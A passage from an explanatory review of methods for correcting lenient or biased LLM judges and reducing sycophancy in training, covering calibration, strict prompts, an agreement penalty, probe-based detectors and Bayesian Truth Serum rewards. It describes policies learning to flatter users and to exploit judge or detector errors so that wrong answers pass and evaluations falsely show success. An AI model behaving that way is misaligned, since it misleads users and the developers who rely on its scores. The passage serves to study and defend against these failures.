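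The researchers tested CaLLM on five preference datasets with an open model of 30 billion parameters as the judge. The median error linked to answer order fell by 64%, to answer length by 60%, and to the judge's own model family by 46%. The largest reductions from existing methods were 36%, 22% and 31%. Naming the groups explicitly cut the length error by another 32% on average. CaLLM can also change which answer wins, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average.

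A method like CaLLM needs many labels. It left an order-related error of 2.8% on the largest dataset, which has about 74,000 comparisons, and 13.4% on the smallest, which has 709.

A developer could use CaLLM against sycophancy by defining a group of comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them, although the researchers did not test this. The labels would have to come from people who judge accuracy well, because CaLLM moves the judge towards whatever the human raters preferred. In two of the five datasets, the people who wrote the prompts also chose the better answers. Shapira and colleagues expect human feedback to favour agreement most under these conditions, so calibrating on such data could make a judge more lenient towards flattery.

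### Telling a judge to be strict

Changing the prompt is cheaper than collecting labels, so a developer with a lenient judge might tell it to be strict. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) tried this with 17 open models on a computer-vision exam taken by 570 students. Two people had each marked every exam out of 35, and their totals differed by 2.61 points on average.

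The neutral prompt described the grader as "strict but fair". The strict prompt's instructions were to give flawed work the lowest defensible score and to give no partial credit for tasks that did not run correctly. With the strict prompt, 14 of the 17 models had an average error above 8 points, and three gave almost every student zero. Commercial models did better, although GPT-5.5's error still rose from 2.43 to 4.43 and Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17.

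The two rules about withholding credit caused the damage, not the harsh tone. When the researchers replaced the word "harsh" with "fair" but kept the rules, one model's average error was still 25 points. A prompt that asked for rigour without those rules pushed the average error above 8 points for only two of 13 models.

On a second exam, in machine learning, the strict prompt increased the error of ten of the 17 models and reduced it for the other seven. Fifteen of the models had been too generous on this exam under the neutral prompt, so the strict prompt offset some of their leniency. A lenient prompt reduced GPT-5.4's error on the first exam from 4.69 to 2.69 because that model had been marking too low. A developer therefore has to measure a judge's error before choosing a prompt, and that still requires human marks.

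Habibullah and colleagues also used such marks to train the judges, fine-tuning five small open models on about 3,900 graded examples from the two exams. Each model then agreed with the human graders at least as well as another human grader did, and switching to a harsh prompt changed its average error by at most 0.32 points.

Safety judges also become more lenient when the policy they apply is worded more leniently, by amounts that are hard to predict. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) asked five models whether an AI agent's actions complied with a written policy. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one, for example by using "should avoid" instead of "must not", changed 32% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 71% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Across all five judges, 515 of the 516 changes were from unsafe to safe.

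Rewording a policy without changing its meaning also altered some verdicts. Moving the exceptions to the start changed 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts, beyond those that changed when Weng and colleagues reran the same prompt. The largest judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no such extra changes. For the other judges, a correction estimated with one wording of the policy may not hold for another.

### Which corrections would change a trained model

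Prediction-powered inference, the Rogan–Gladen estimator and Jain and colleagues' regression can give a developer a more accurate estimate of how good a policy is. But they correct an average without changing the reward for any individual answer, so they don't affect what the policy learns.

Subtracting an offset or equating scores linearly makes almost no difference in GRPO, which already removes shifts and rescalings. Neither correction changes the order of the answers, and PEBS doesn't either. The two corrections matter mainly when the absolute level of the scores is important, as with a fixed pass mark.

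They can't separate answers that tie at the maximum score. In the Great Wall example, both corrections and the better agreeing answer scored the maximum of 5. Subtracting that judge's mean error of 1.75 would leave all three tied at 3.25.

The 20-essay monitor would catch a provider's update in the middle of a training run, but not a policy that had learned to write wrong answers the judge accepts, as happened in Wang's experiments. The judge's scores for the 20 essays would stay the same in that case, so people would have to mark some of the policy's latest answers to detect the problem.

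A veto, CaLLM's adjustments, separate calls for each criterion and a stricter prompt can all change the relative scores of answers to the same prompt, so they could change what a model learns. The veto would probably help only a little. Its acceptance rate is 26 percentage points higher for valid feedback than for invalid feedback, compared with a gap of about 21 points for a typical single judge in the same study. If the judges are too severe, a veto would make matters worse, because fewer of them are needed to reject a right answer. Yue and Vance's juries failed to protect a model even when rejection required a majority, because the judges made the same mistakes.

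A stricter prompt could have similar side effects. It might stop a judge from accepting flattery, but it might equally make the judge reject good corrections. A lower pass rate or a smaller mean error would not show which had happened. An adjustment aimed at sycophancy has to treat agreement and correction differently.

### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues work out how large such a correction needs to be. Their method subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false claim by the user:

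$$r_{\text{corrected}}(y) = r(y) - \lambda A(y)$$

Here $A(y)$ is 1 if the answer agrees and 0 if it doesn't. Their Theorem 6 gives the smallest penalty that keeps training from making the model agree more often than it did at the start:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{M_{\text{agree}}}{M_{\text{correct}}}\right)$$

$M$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's answers of each kind, calculated from the uncorrected rewards. In the Great Wall example, the judge that favours agreement gives the agreeing answers 5 and 4 and the corrections 4 and 3. With $\beta = 1$, the two averages are 101.5 and 37.3, which makes the penalty one point. After the penalty, both kinds of answer score 4 and 3, so agreement stays at 50% instead of rising to 73%. With the accurate judge, $M_{\text{correct}}$ is already larger, so the penalty is zero.

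This policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one that the uncorrected reward would have produced, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model. The penalty doesn't change the relative probabilities of any two agreeing answers, or of any two corrections, so the model keeps whatever else it learned from the reward about tone, detail and clarity.

The penalty only prevents an increase in sycophancy. The judge had given agreeing answers two extra points, and the penalty removes one of them. Removing both would have reduced agreement to 27%, the same level as with the accurate judge. A developer who wants a model less sycophantic than the starting model needs a larger penalty than the theorem prescribes.

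Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation, and the results might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false claim. This penalty keeps average agreement from rising, but agreement could still rise on some prompts and fall on others. Both versions require the developer to know which claims are false, because a penalty on all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right.

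Shapira and colleagues have not tested their penalty. They cite *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024), which subtracted a similar term from a reward model's scores. Papadatos and Freedman detected sycophancy with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the reward model's internal activity while the model processes an answer. They scaled the penalty so that it typically varied three quarters as much as the original reward.

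For the test, a language model gave feedback on 300 poems. The user's message either expressed no opinion of the poem or said that the user really liked or really disliked it. GPT-4 then judged whether the stated opinion had made the feedback more positive. Papadatos and Freedman measured sycophancy as how much more often this happened when the user said they liked the poem than when they said they disliked it.

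They generated up to 32 pieces of feedback for each request and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more candidates made the selected feedback more sycophantic with the original reward, but less sycophantic with the penalty. The experiment did not establish whether the less sycophantic feedback was also a fairer assessment of the poems.

Because this was selection and not training, the language model could not adapt to the probe. Papadatos and Freedman note that probes can be brittle, and Shapira and colleagues warn that optimising against any imperfect detector risks exploiting its errors. Agreement can be hard to recognise, for example when an answer gives only the evidence for the user's claim without endorsing it.

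Suppose the developer in the Great Wall example applies the one-point penalty, but the detector misses the better agreeing answer because its agreement is only implied. That answer keeps its score of 5, while the explicit one drops to 3. After training with $\beta = 1$, the model agrees with the user 69% of the time, up from 50%, but the detector finds agreement in only 8% of answers, down from 25%. A developer who used the same detector for the penalty and for evaluation would wrongly conclude that the penalty had worked.

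A probe also requires access to the reward model's internal activity, which developers usually don't have when they pay to use another company's judge. They could have a second language model look for agreement instead, but a policy could learn to exploit that model's errors too.

### Training with the Bayesian Truth Serum

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, rather than a judge or a detector, to compute the reward. Drazen Prelec published this method in 2004 to encourage honest answers to questions whose answers nobody can check.

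The model receives a true-or-false question together with the user's opinion and writes a group of responses. Each response contains an answer and a prediction of how many responses in the group will say "true". An answer earns an information score if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

$$I = \ln\frac{\text{share of the group giving this answer}}{\text{share the group predicted}}$$

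The predicted share is the geometric mean of the individual predictions. A further term, the prediction score, rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose the user wrongly believes a claim is true. Two of eight responses say "true" and six say "false", but every response predicted that 40% would say "true". The answer "false" has an information score of ln(0.75/0.60), or 0.22, and "true" has ln(0.25/0.40), or −0.47, so GRPO makes "false" more likely. The score doesn't always favor the majority answer. If every response had predicted that only 15% would say "true", then "true" would have scored 0.51 and "false" −0.13.

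The theory behind the method assumes that respondents treat their own beliefs as evidence about everyone else's. A respondent who thinks a claim is false will expect "false" to be a more common answer than the group predicts, and so expects to gain by giving it. Mytsyk and colleagues treat the model's responses as such respondents. Under this and other assumptions, they prove that in a very large group a sycophantic answer has a lower expected reward than an honest one, even if some of the other responses are sycophantic.

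In the main test, training reduced the share of answers that the model changed under user pressure from 23% to 4%, and raised its accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%. The method did about as well as GRPO with rewards for correct answers and two earlier methods that also train on correct answers, but it used considerably more computing power than the two earlier methods. This is more direct evidence than the poem experiment, because the model's own behaviour changed.

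The reason the method works is less clear. The improvement disappeared when Mytsyk and colleagues removed the prediction score, perhaps because a response can then raise its information score by predicting that its own answer will be rare. Yet the Peer Truth Serum, a related method that uses no predictions, also reduced sycophancy, while two variants that don't give rarer answers a higher reward did not. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the extra reward for rare answers reduces sycophancy, although they compared only four methods on one dataset.

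When all the responses give the same answer and predict it correctly, they all score zero, and the model learns nothing from the reward. A model that always gives in to the user would therefore keep doing so. The method also relies on the model's existing beliefs, so it can't correct a misconception that the model shares with the user. Finally, it depends on answers that a program can count, such as true and false. Praise for a bad poem can take many forms, and Mytsyk and colleagues' version of the reward has no way to group them.
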